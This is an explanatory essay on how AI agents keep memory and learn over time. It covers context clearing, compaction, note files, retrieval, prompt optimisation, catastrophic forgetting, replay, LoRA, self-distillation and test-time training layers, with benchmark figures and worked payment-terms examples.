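Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its billing program to a new payment provider, a three-day job. The owner mentions at the start that the agent must not rename anything in the refunds table, because the accountant's software reads it directly. On the first day the agent makes the program retry failed payments, finds in a test that this sometimes charges customers twice, and removes the retry. By evening the context is nearly full, mostly with files and test logs.

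The least drastic remedy is to delete old tool results. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, calls this tool-result clearing. The harness replaces the contents of an old file or log with a short placeholder but keeps the record that the agent opened it. If the agent needs the file again, it can reopen it. It can't recover the log of the double charge this way, because it has since removed the code that caused the charge and a new test run won't reproduce it. In a 2025 internal test of multi-step searching, Anthropic found that clearing improved performance by 29 per cent, and by 39 per cent when combined with a note file.

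If that doesn't free enough space, the harness uses compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model summarises the older turns while the latest ones stay word for word. A testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute starts compaction at 90 per cent of the window by default and, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*, first warns the model to save what it needs. The shop's agent might replace 900,000 tokens with a summary of 3,000. The summary will probably include the rule about the refunds table, but it may leave out the reason for removing the retry, and on the second day the agent could put the retry back, much as Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation. Later compactions make this worse because each new summary draws on the last one instead of the original conversation. If a detail has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 35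 per cent chance of surviving ten.

The agent can keep the reason by writing it in a note file while the log is still in context. Compaction doesn't change notes, and the agent can also read them in the next session. But the agent has to guess what it will need. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that every memory system that condenses its input has this problem, because it must choose what to keep before it sees the questions.

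Once the notes are too long to read in full, the agent needs retrieval. Typically, software converts each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current request, and puts the closest matches into the context. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes an early system, MemGPT, that instead lets the model itself move facts between its context and an outside store. In its model announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI introduced a combination of these methods in its coding agent, Codex. Codex keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search the earlier windows, so it could find the double-charge log even if no note mentions it. But it has to start that search itself, and little would prompt it to if nothing in its context shows that anyone ever tried a retry.

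On the third day the agent divides the remaining work, giving invoices to one subagent and subscriptions to another, each with its own context. A subagent can read half a million tokens and send back half a page, so the main agent's context only has to hold the half page. Information can get lost in both directions. If the main agent leaves the rule about refunds out of its instructions, a subagent may rename a column, and if the subagent doesn't report the change, the main agent won't find out. The two subagents may also make incompatible choices, because neither sees the other's work.

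A month later the shop wants a change. OpenAI's *Memories*, a page of the Codex documentation, says the agent can carry over preferences and known pitfalls from earlier sessions, but advises teams to put rules that must always apply in a separate instruction file. The shop should follow that advice for the accountant's sake.

### Better text, or a trained cache

The shop's agent writes its notes as it works. GEPA and ACE, two methods from 2025, improve the text given to a model more systematically, without changing its weights.

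GEPA improves a prompt through repeated revision. It runs the model on some practice tasks, then has a model read the full record of the attempts, including error messages, and revise the prompt to address what went wrong. If the revised prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates. It chooses the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one practice task, rather than always taking the one with the highest average. A prompt that is mediocre overall but unusually good at handling refunds, for example, can therefore still be chosen. The method needs a way to score the attempts and practice tasks that resemble the real ones.

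ACE, or agentic context engineering, maintains a playbook, a list of short entries such as "check whether the first payment went through before retrying". The model attempts a task, draws lessons from it, and turns them into small edits that add or change single entries. Ordinary software merges the edits into the list, so the model never has to rewrite the whole playbook and can't accidentally shrink it to a paragraph.

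Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared ACE with putting logs of earlier attempts in the context (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026). One of their tests was AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated phone apps. Qwen3.5-27B completed 66 per cent of the tasks without any memory and 73 per cent with all the logs. With ACE, it completed 76 per cent when ACE had the correct solutions to learn from, but only 65 per cent when it didn't. For the smaller GPT-5 Mini, the logs raised the score from 14 to 23 per cent, while ACE lowered it to 10 even with the correct solutions. An agent at work often can't tell whether it succeeded, so 65 per cent is probably the more realistic ACE result for Qwen.

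Cartridges, also from 2025, compress a document into a small KV cache. Engineers train this cache by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, rather than having the model compute a much larger one by reading. The model first generates practice conversations about parts of the document. The cache is then trained so that the model's next-token predictions match those it makes with the text in context. Training the cache only to predict the document would make the model good at reciting it but worse at answering questions about it.

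Making a cartridge takes far more computation than reading the document once, so it is worthwhile only when many requests use the same material, such as the payment provider's manual. A cartridge is also harder to correct than a note, because nobody can open it and edit the relevant line if the provider changes a fee.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an agent unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan its moves. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so an agent that has to rediscover a rule loses points even if it wins.

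In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and uses OpenAI's compaction when the conversation gets long. The best scores were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, but they came from different reasoning-effort settings.

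| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap is therefore between 36 and 80 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had offered an explanation in July, based on the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

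Both of Astra's tests used the same weights and games, so the gap comes from what the harness passed on. Astra could learn a new game from experience, but the standard harness made it lose much of what it had worked out. This is strong evidence that memory within a task can severely limit a model, and that engineers can remove this limit without retraining the model or enlarging its context window. The adapter also cost less, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 with maximum effort.

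It is less clear which part of the adapter caused the improvement. The adapter raised Astra's score by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain may therefore come from the fuller record of the conversation or from compaction. Testing each change alone would settle this.

The harness doesn't explain all of Astra's gain over Sol either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent Sol scored in the standard harness. In that same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still 55 points more than Sol. Some of that gain may come from better notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense, with a shorthand the model had invented for objects, rules and planned moves.

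The result has little bearing on learning that lasts. Each game has fixed rules and a clear end, and the gap between the harnesses concerns what Astra retained during a game. The shop's agent, by contrast, has to remember the refunds table a month later, after some of the other rules have changed.

### The case for better notes

Some users of these tools expect notes to be enough for that too. They call the approach "prosaic continual learning", because it needs no breakthrough. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories that stay in its context permanently, plus detailed documentation it can open when needed. If every task adds 1,000 tokens of memories and the agent does ten tasks a day, half of a million-token window will last 50 days. If most memories only pointed to the documentation, it would last a year or more. Meanwhile the developer releases a better model, which takes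 over the notes and condenses them.

On this view, notes have worked badly so far because they are hard to write. The model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy would lack, and predict how that copy will react to a given sentence. Companies could train this skill directly. One copy would do a task and write notes, and fresh copies would use them on similar tasks and a few unrelated ones. The reward would be all the scores combined, minus a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. No experiment has tested this proposal, but it uses only training methods that companies already have.

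Supporters of using notes concede that they give a model information rather than ability. Ability would improve only with each new model, so notes alone don't solve the poor generalisation that Sutskever describes.

### Stale, irrelevant and worn-out memories

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems in simulated conversations that ran over 50 sessions. Facts about budgets, projects or diets accumulated, resembled one another and sometimes changed. The table shows five of the systems, all run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

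| Memory design | Facts no longer in memory | Loss of accuracy on facts still in memory | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages, found by search | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS, extracted items found by search | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Memory that the model keeps consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

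The designs that store everything lose nothing, but as similar entries pile up, the search returns the wrong ones, such as another customer's budget or last month's. The model usually answers with the wrong entry instead of abstaining. The consolidating memory keeps up with updates but loses facts that stay the same.

Self-managed notes did best here, which supports the optimists. So does the fact that the same design lost 76 per cent of the facts with GPT-4o mini, an older model. But switching to a new model may not go as smoothly as the optimists expect. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was replaced partway through by Haiku 5.5, which condensed more aggressively, the consolidating memory lost an additional 64 per cent of its stored facts.

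Testing memory with direct questions also overstates how well it works. A user is more likely to ask for an email to "my gym" than to ask which gym it is, and accuracy fell when a request depended on a remembered fact without asking for it directly.

The 50 sessions total about 122,000 tokens, so a current context window could hold the whole history several times over. A strong model with all of it in context answered nearly every question, so at this length a plain long context beats most memory systems. Even with the full history, though, models got worse at counting items as the number of items grew.

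Repeated rewriting can damage lessons that started out correct. Zhang and colleagues took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions one at a time, having it revise its written lessons after each. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54 per cent. When it wrote the lessons in one go from the full set of solutions, it still solved all 19. Zhang's project page for *Useful memories become faulty* shows how one lesson, for a puzzle about recolouring the largest object, became vaguer. The first version said to look for the maximum size. After 50 rounds, the lesson mentioned only the maximum of an unspecified numeric attribute.

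Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, but the decline also appeared in ten repeated runs on a larger set, and in newer models that had full control of their memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 and fell to 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40 per cent without memory, rose to 58 and fell back to 48. Agents that could choose to keep the original examples did about twice as well as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. But keeping the original examples can't be a permanent solution, because they pile up without limit, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

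### When earlier work is worth remembering

A memory can help only if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones, and many tests don't ensure this. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary task sequences with sequences of coding, research and language tasks designed so that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or working methods are useful again later. The designed sequences showed more clearly which memory designs picked up reusable experience, whereas the ordinary ones made the designs hard to tell apart. On the ordinary sequences and on separate test tasks, memory often brought little benefit and sometimes made the agent worse. An agent that seems unable to learn from its notes may therefore just have been tested on tasks that offered nothing useful to record.

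*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) traces some of the harm to lessons that agents apply to the wrong kind of task. In a twelve-round code-repair test, the agent checked each new lesson by running code and filed it under a family of tasks. Retrieving only lessons from the matching family, from the same stored set, raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816. Over 27 further sequences, this method beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates. The families in this benchmark recur and have clear boundaries, whereas the shop's agent would first have to recognise that a missing-invoice complaint and a failed subscription renewal are both cases of the retry problem.

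## What happens when a trained model's weights are updated?

Notes and summaries don't change a model's weights. To make a model more skilled at a job, rather than better informed about it, an engineer can train its weights on the new experience. But this training risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities.

### Why a step towards one task can undo another

Suppose a tiny model with two weights, *a* and *b*, sets the payment terms on a firm's invoices. An ordinary customer gets *a* days to pay, and a hospital gets *a* + *b*. Training on ordinary invoices has set *a* to 30 and left *b* at 0. The firm then decides to give hospitals 60 days, and an engineer trains the model only on hospital invoices.

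The model's answer for hospitals is 30 days too low. Both weights affect that answer equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount. With a step size of one half, a becomes 45 and b becomes 15. Hospitals now get 60 days, but ordinary customers get 45. Setting both weights to 30 would have been right for everyone, but nothing in the hospital invoices favours that solution.

In a language model the same thing happens across billions of weights. If g is the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to each weight, then a small training step of size η on the new task gives

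change in old error ≈ −η Σⱼ gⱼ(old) gⱼ(new)

where the sum runs over all the weights. A weight for which the two gradients have opposite signs makes the old task worse. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found such conflicts in 50 to 75 per cent of a model's weights. The other weights generally helped the old task too little to make up for it.

Training a model on one task can make it much worse at another. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training a Qwen3 model on medical exam questions cut its score on grade-school maths by 32.5 points. Choosing training examples with moderate gradients reduced the drop to 2.5 points.

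Larger models may have more room to keep tasks apart. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) compared the gradient of a rare task with that of ordinary text, on the neurons most involved in the task. The gradients overlapped by chance in a model with 20 million parameters and hardly at all in one with a billion. But Hou and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one to seven billion parameters. They also cite evidence that some of the measured forgetting is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the old task.

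### Losing the ability to learn

A model can also become slower to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In the payment example, forgetting causes the model to give ordinary customers the wrong terms, while loss of plasticity would mean that it needed far more examples to learn a new rule after many rule changes.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and threw the copy away. The larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster with each cycle, but all of them eventually became slower. The point at which this began fits

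T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the vocabulary tables, and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks. By this formula, decline would start after 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion in one with seven billion.

Epoch AI estimates one worker's text at 35 million tokens a year, so it would take more than 50,000 years to reach 1.8 trillion. Updates on one worker's text are therefore unlikely to cause the problem by themselves. A company that keeps training one model on trillions of tokens is more likely to have it, although the measured effect is small and the formula extrapolates well beyond the models tested.

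*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that abrupt switches between tasks cause part of the loss of plasticity, and that gradual change reduces it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found the loss in three small models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches can't be the whole cause. They don't know the full cause. In one model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, but no such measure tracked the decline in every model.

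### Replaying old data

The simplest protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the payment example, mixing in ordinary invoices would pull *a* back to 30 and leave the whole correction in *b*. Replay lets all the weights change, but it requires a sample of the old data.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. Outsiders rarely have that data, but a language model can generate similar text to replay instead. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) says that Jupiter-N, a model built on the open Nemotron 3 Super, was trained with both kinds of replay. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which models of up to 10 billion parameters learned a new body of text with almost no loss of performance on the old, using only a small amount of replay.

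Replay can even help the model learn the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, report that replay made the new data up to 1.87 times as effective in a model with 150 million parameters. In models with 8 billion parameters, it raised success at navigating websites by 4.5 per cent.

But no mixture of old and new data can make a model hold more than its capacity allows, so some forgetting is eventually unavoidable. The amount of data to rehearse also grows with the model's experience, as Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*.

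### Changing fewer weights

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, called an adapter, while the original weights stay frozen. It needs the same kind of examples as ordinary fine-tuning. For a d × d weight matrix W, LoRA trains a d × r matrix B and an r × d matrix A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If d is 8,192 and r is 16, the adapter has 262,144 weights, compared with 67 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is attached, the model can still do worse at tasks it could do before.

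LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but it also tends to learn less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained on several tasks in turn ended with an average accuracy of 59.5 per cent with LoRA and 64.5 per cent with full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning caused more forgetting. That model classifies text rather than writing it, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. LoRA's tendency to learn less may be partly fixable. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that adapters spread their changes over far fewer directions than their rank, r, allows. Adding a penalty for this reduced the models' error on Wikipedia text at every tested r of 16 or more.

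Lin and colleagues confined updates much more tightly. They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token reads only a few. To teach the model a fact, they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model a batch of paraphrases of the fact and counted how often it read each slot.
2. They ranked the slots, favouring those that it read often for this fact but rarely in ordinary text.
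3. They updated the top 500 slots and froze everything else.

In the payment example, this would mean changing only b. After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts this way, one at a time, its score on a separate set of questions had dropped by 11 per cent. The drop was 71 per cent with LoRA and 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, and the model learned no more of the new facts with either. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot the model had read, severe forgetting returned, perhaps because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar.

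Their model had its memory table from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such tables to models that are already trained and also reports minimal forgetting. Both papers mainly test recall of facts, so they provide little evidence about skills such as editing in a house style.

### Training on the model's own attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, which software or a person must be able to score. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If all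 eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two approaches on maths, chemistry and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. At similar scores on the new task, GRPO left earlier abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from what it would have said before:

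D = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all possible answers. A curve based on D explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96 per cent in a small image-recognition task. In the image task, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the model's existing answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from staying close to the old model.

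Self-distillation is meant to provide this benefit with richer feedback. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called SDFT, which needs expert demonstrations but no scores. The model first answers a question unaided. A copy of the model that is also given an expert's answer then computes the probability it would give each token in the model's answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Training can change all the weights, but the copy's probabilities stay fairly close to the model's own.

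Researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened in 2025. They compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a copy of the model with the new material in its context acts as the teacher. The model answered 89 per cent of the questions fully correctly after SDFT and 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. With no training but the right article in its context, it reached 91 per cent. On questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts, it scored 98 per cent after SDFT and 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In a separate test, SDFT taught the model three skills in sequence without the loss of earlier ones. SDFT took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and it produced worse results in a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at learning from context to be a good teacher.

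*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces SDPO, which replaces the demonstration with feedback on the model's attempt, such as an error message. In one example, a model writes code to list the numbers up to n and wrongly includes n, and the feedback is that n should be left out. With this feedback in context, the same model assigns a lower probability to the tokens that caused the mistake, so training can correct those tokens instead of penalizing the whole answer. On recent programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8 per cent and GRPO 41.2. Average scores on other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

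SDPO did much worse in *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used it to train a model on maths, science, tool use and programming in sequence. The maths score rose from 33 to 56 per cent after the first stage but fell back to 34 per cent by the end, and tool use finished at 10 per cent. In a version whose teacher changed continuously with the model, scores fell to nearly zero. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the starting model in every category.

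*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that self-distillation can learn a new task while preserving old solutions. The collapse shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to every real training run. Wang and colleagues think that feedback on every token also reinforces the teacher's quirks, which pass to the next teacher. Updating the teacher only at intervals repaired much of the damage in maths training. The successful SDFT sequence used expert demonstrations, which may have kept its teacher more reliable. Neither test had more than four stages, while an employee may learn hundreds of small lessons in a year.

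### Models that write their own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a model turns new material into its own training data. The model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and trains a LoRA adapter on those notes. The adapted model then answers questions about the passage, and reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of notes that led to correct answers.

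A 7-billion-parameter model was tested on questions about passages without having them in context. It answered 32.7 per cent correctly before any training and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. Training on notes it had learned to write through SEAL raised this to 47.0 per cent, slightly more than training on notes by the much stronger GPT-4.1. But each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds to test, and the model's accuracy on earlier passages fell as it learned new ones.

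In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, the model writes its own update instructions, including which layers to change. After being updated on 100 passages one after another, it correctly answered 20.5 per cent of questions about earlier passages, compared with 1.3 per cent for SEAL. The original model scored 28.2 per cent before seeing any of the passages, so both methods destroyed more useful knowledge than they added. Choosing layers made little difference to retention, since always updating the last ten gave 20.1 per cent.

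The method did better when it only had to absorb one long document at a time. On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it scored 42.3 per cent, compared with 38.0 for the same model with the full text in context. On longer documents, the scores were 37.0 and 35.5. These tests used only 40 and 20 documents, so the differences may be due to chance.

### Feedback, privacy and a version for every customer

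These methods need scores for eight attempts or an expert demonstration, and workplaces rarely supply either. A manager who writes "this looks wrong" has given neither, and a wrong invoice may count as a success if nobody checks it. Lin and colleagues warn that a model is especially likely to lose general abilities when it is trained on very little data, such as one user's preference in a single message. Shenfeld and colleagues list learning from noisy examples and from user conversations as future work.

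Training a shared model on many customers' corrections would provide more data, but the model could reveal private information, such as one firm's prices, to a competitor. A company can delete a stored note when a customer asks, but nobody can reliably remove one lesson from weights that thousands of others have also changed. Giving each customer separate weights keeps its information from other customers and lets the company delete the whole set, but then no customer benefits from another's experience.

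We can estimate how much storage separate weights would take for an 80-layer model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The adapter in the table has r = 16 and covers two grids of 8,192 × 8,192 weights per layer, so it has 42 million weights in all. The memory table is the same size as the one Lin and colleagues used in their much smaller model.

| Stored for each customer | One customer | A million customers |
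|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the model | 140 GB | 140,000 TB |
| Memory table | 2 GB | 2,000 TB |
| LoRA adapter | 84 MB | 84 TB |

A million adapters would fit on five 20 TB disks, while a million full copies of the model would need 7,000. The difference matters even more in a chip's fast memory. A server with 1.44 TB of fast memory could hold either ten full copies or one shared model and about 15,000 adapters, without reserving any room for KV caches.

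Full copies also use the chips inefficiently. A server normally reads the shared weights once to produce the next token for many users, but with separate copies it has to read each one. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay, expects this to keep personal weight updates out of ordinary chat services at first. It describes companies as more likely customers, since they might pay for a model trained on their own code and documents. Adapters reduce this inefficiency because users still share the main model. However, an adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so the provider has to keep the customer's data and retrain the adapter for every new release.

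### Retraining every month

As a middle course, a company can collect records of its model's work, use them to train one set of weights for all customers, and release the updated model at regular intervals. It can filter the records, mix in old training data and test the model before each release.

Hou and colleagues note that companies update released models in successive versions, and that each round of training can erode what earlier rounds taught. OpenAI limited this damage in InstructGPT, an early assistant model, by mixing pretraining updates into its reinforcement learning. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a hypothetical monthly cycle in which Anthropic trains its next model on successful Claude Code sessions.

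The post calls such a retraining cycle "only a bandaid", because it improves the model's general picture of the world but not its record of the present situation. Another objection is that retraining improves the next model, not the one in use. Suppose a company collects records for a month and then needs two weeks for training and tests. A correction from the first day takes about six weeks to reach the customer, and the model may repeat the mistake every day until then. Even after the release, a lesson that applies to only one firm may be lost. If 999 firms give hospitals 30 days to pay and one gives them 60, a shared model will default to 30 days unless its context identifies the exception.

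Retraining more often would shorten the wait but wouldn't preserve a rule that only one firm uses. A provider could use the monthly release for lessons that hold across firms and train a small adapter overnight for each firm's own rules. Until the next morning, the correction would still have to stay in the context or a note.

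## Can an architecture learn while it reads?

To avoid even an overnight delay between a correction and the change to the weights, some researchers build learning into the network, so that part of it changes with every passage it reads. Several 2026 models already use the simplest version, the fixed-size state that linear attention keeps instead of a growing cache.

### One step of learning in a small matrix

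That state is a matrix M. Given a key k, it returns the product Mk. When the text pairs k with a value v, the error in recalling v is

E(M) = ½‖v − Mk‖²

which is half the squared distance between the right value and the recalled one. Raising the entry in row i and column j of M changes the i-th recalled number in proportion to kⱼ, so the slope of the error with respect to that entry is −(v − Mk)ᵢkⱼ. One step of gradient descent with step size β therefore gives

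M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule. A layer that applies it at every token trains a tiny linear model as it reads, with the keys as inputs and the values as correct answers. If k has length one and β is 1, the layer recalls the value for k exactly after a single step.

Suppose such a memory stores a firm's invoicing terms. The key identifies the type of customer, and the value gives the days to pay and the number of copies. The memory starts empty, and β is 1. The last column gives the two rows of M, separated by a slash.

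| Text read | Key | Value to store | Value recalled | Error | M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | (1, 0) | (30, 1) | (0, 0) | (30, 1) | 30, 0 / 1, 0 |
| Hospitals | (0, 1) | (60, 2) | (0, 0) | (60, 2) | 30, 60 / 1, 2 |
| New terms for ordinary customers | (1, 0) | (45, 1) | (30, 1) | (15, 0) | 45, 60 / 1, 2 |
| Clinics | (0.6, 0.8) | (45, 2) | (75, 2.2) | (−30, −0.2) | 27, 36 / 0.88, 1.84 |

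In the third row, the memory replaces 30 days with 45 and leaves what it stored about the hospitals unchanged. Plain linear attention would add the new value to the old one and return 75 days. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) points out that linear attention also takes gradient steps, but computes each one from the initial memory. Linear attention therefore never corrects for what it has already stored.

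The clinics' key overlaps with the other two, so the last step corrects the terms for clinics but leaves ordinary customers with 27 days instead of 45 and hospitals with 36 instead of 60. More training can't fix this, because a matrix that returns 45 days for ordinary customers and 60 for hospitals must return 0.6 × 45 + 0.8 × 60 = 75 for clinics.

### Replacing the matrix with a network

A small neural network could hold all three rules, because its output doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the answers for the other keys. A test-time training layer uses such a network, g, as its memory. For each token x it computes

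ℓ(W) = ‖g(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖², then W ← W − η∇ℓ(W)

and outputs g(θ_Q x; W). The matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q produce the key, value and query. Ordinary training sets them in advance, in an outer loop that rewards choices which make the inner learning useful. While the model reads, only W changes. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) traces this idea back to the "fast weights" of the early 1990s and puts linear attention and the delta rule in the same family. All of them keep a compact state that earlier tokens write and later tokens read.

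Tandon and colleagues dropped the separate recall exercise. In their end-to-end version, the model practises what it will be tested on, predicting the next token. After every 1,000 tokens or so it updates some of its ordinary weights:

W ← W − η × (average of ∇ℓₜ(W) over those tokens)

where ℓₜ is the error in predicting token t. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so anything older has to survive in the weights. The updates affect the last quarter of the network's blocks, and each of those blocks has a second set of weights that never changes, to protect what the model learned in training.

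The method depends heavily on how the starting weights are trained. Tandon and colleagues first tried it on a toy model without attention. When they trained the model normally and then updated it as it read, it did only slightly better than with no memory at all. It almost matched full attention when they instead trained the starting weights so that the model would do well *after* its updates. This second kind of training is slow because it has to differentiate through the updates. At 8,000 tokens, where most training takes place, it took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention.

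The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. At every context length up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than a full-attention transformer of the same size, and it processed the longest inputs 2.7 times as fast. Models with test-time training layers or Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule design with added forgetting, performed worse relative to the transformer as the context grew.

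However, most of the model's lead over full attention came from early in the text, and part of it came from the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had made any update. Tandon and colleagues think this is probably because weights that will soon change don't have to suit every possible future text. The end of the context provides better evidence of learning, because the model still performed as well as full attention there although it could attend to only a sixteenth of the text.

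The end-to-end model retained little detail from what it read. In three needle-in-a-haystack tests at 128,000 tokens, it found 6, 5 and 3 per cent of the hidden items, while full attention found 99, 86 and 64 per cent. A model like this might learn how a firm writes contracts by reading them, and still be unable to identify which supplier signed the one on page nine.

### Adding the learner to an existing model

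Training a new architecture from scratch is expensive, so Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, turned part of an existing model into the memory. They kept full attention and updated one matrix, W, in some of the feed-forward blocks that follow it:

W ← W + ηV̂ᵀZ

Z contains the block's internal activity for a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens, and V̂ contains the targets. Feng and colleagues use a learned blend of the tokens that follow as the target, whereas earlier methods used the current token itself. In a text containing "order 417 Hamburg", the older target links 417 with itself, which doesn't help the model predict what comes after it later. The new target links 417 with Hamburg, so the model gives Hamburg a higher probability when 417 comes up again. They prove this for a simplified case in which different tokens have nearly perpendicular representations.

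Unlike the delta rule, this update doesn't subtract what the matrix already returns. That lets the chips compute the updates for all chunks at once and add them up. But if order 417 is later redirected to Bremen, the old link stays in the matrix beside the new one. The attention layers may resolve the conflict as long as both passages are in the window.

The method improves long-context scores slightly. Feng and colleagues gave two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same 35 billion tokens of further training, one with the method and one without. The method raised the RULER score from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000 tokens but lowered it from 96.6 to 96.1 at 4,000 tokens. In their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the score at 64,000 tokens rose from 67.9 to 70.6. Rescaling the position encoding, which involves no learning during use, raised the same baseline to 81.3, and the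 method then added another 1.2 points. Later papers are still changing the method. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* uses a different target, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates depend on the query.

### Titans and surprise

Google's Titans design, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, introduced, also trains a small network to recall values from keys. It adds two controls:

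Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

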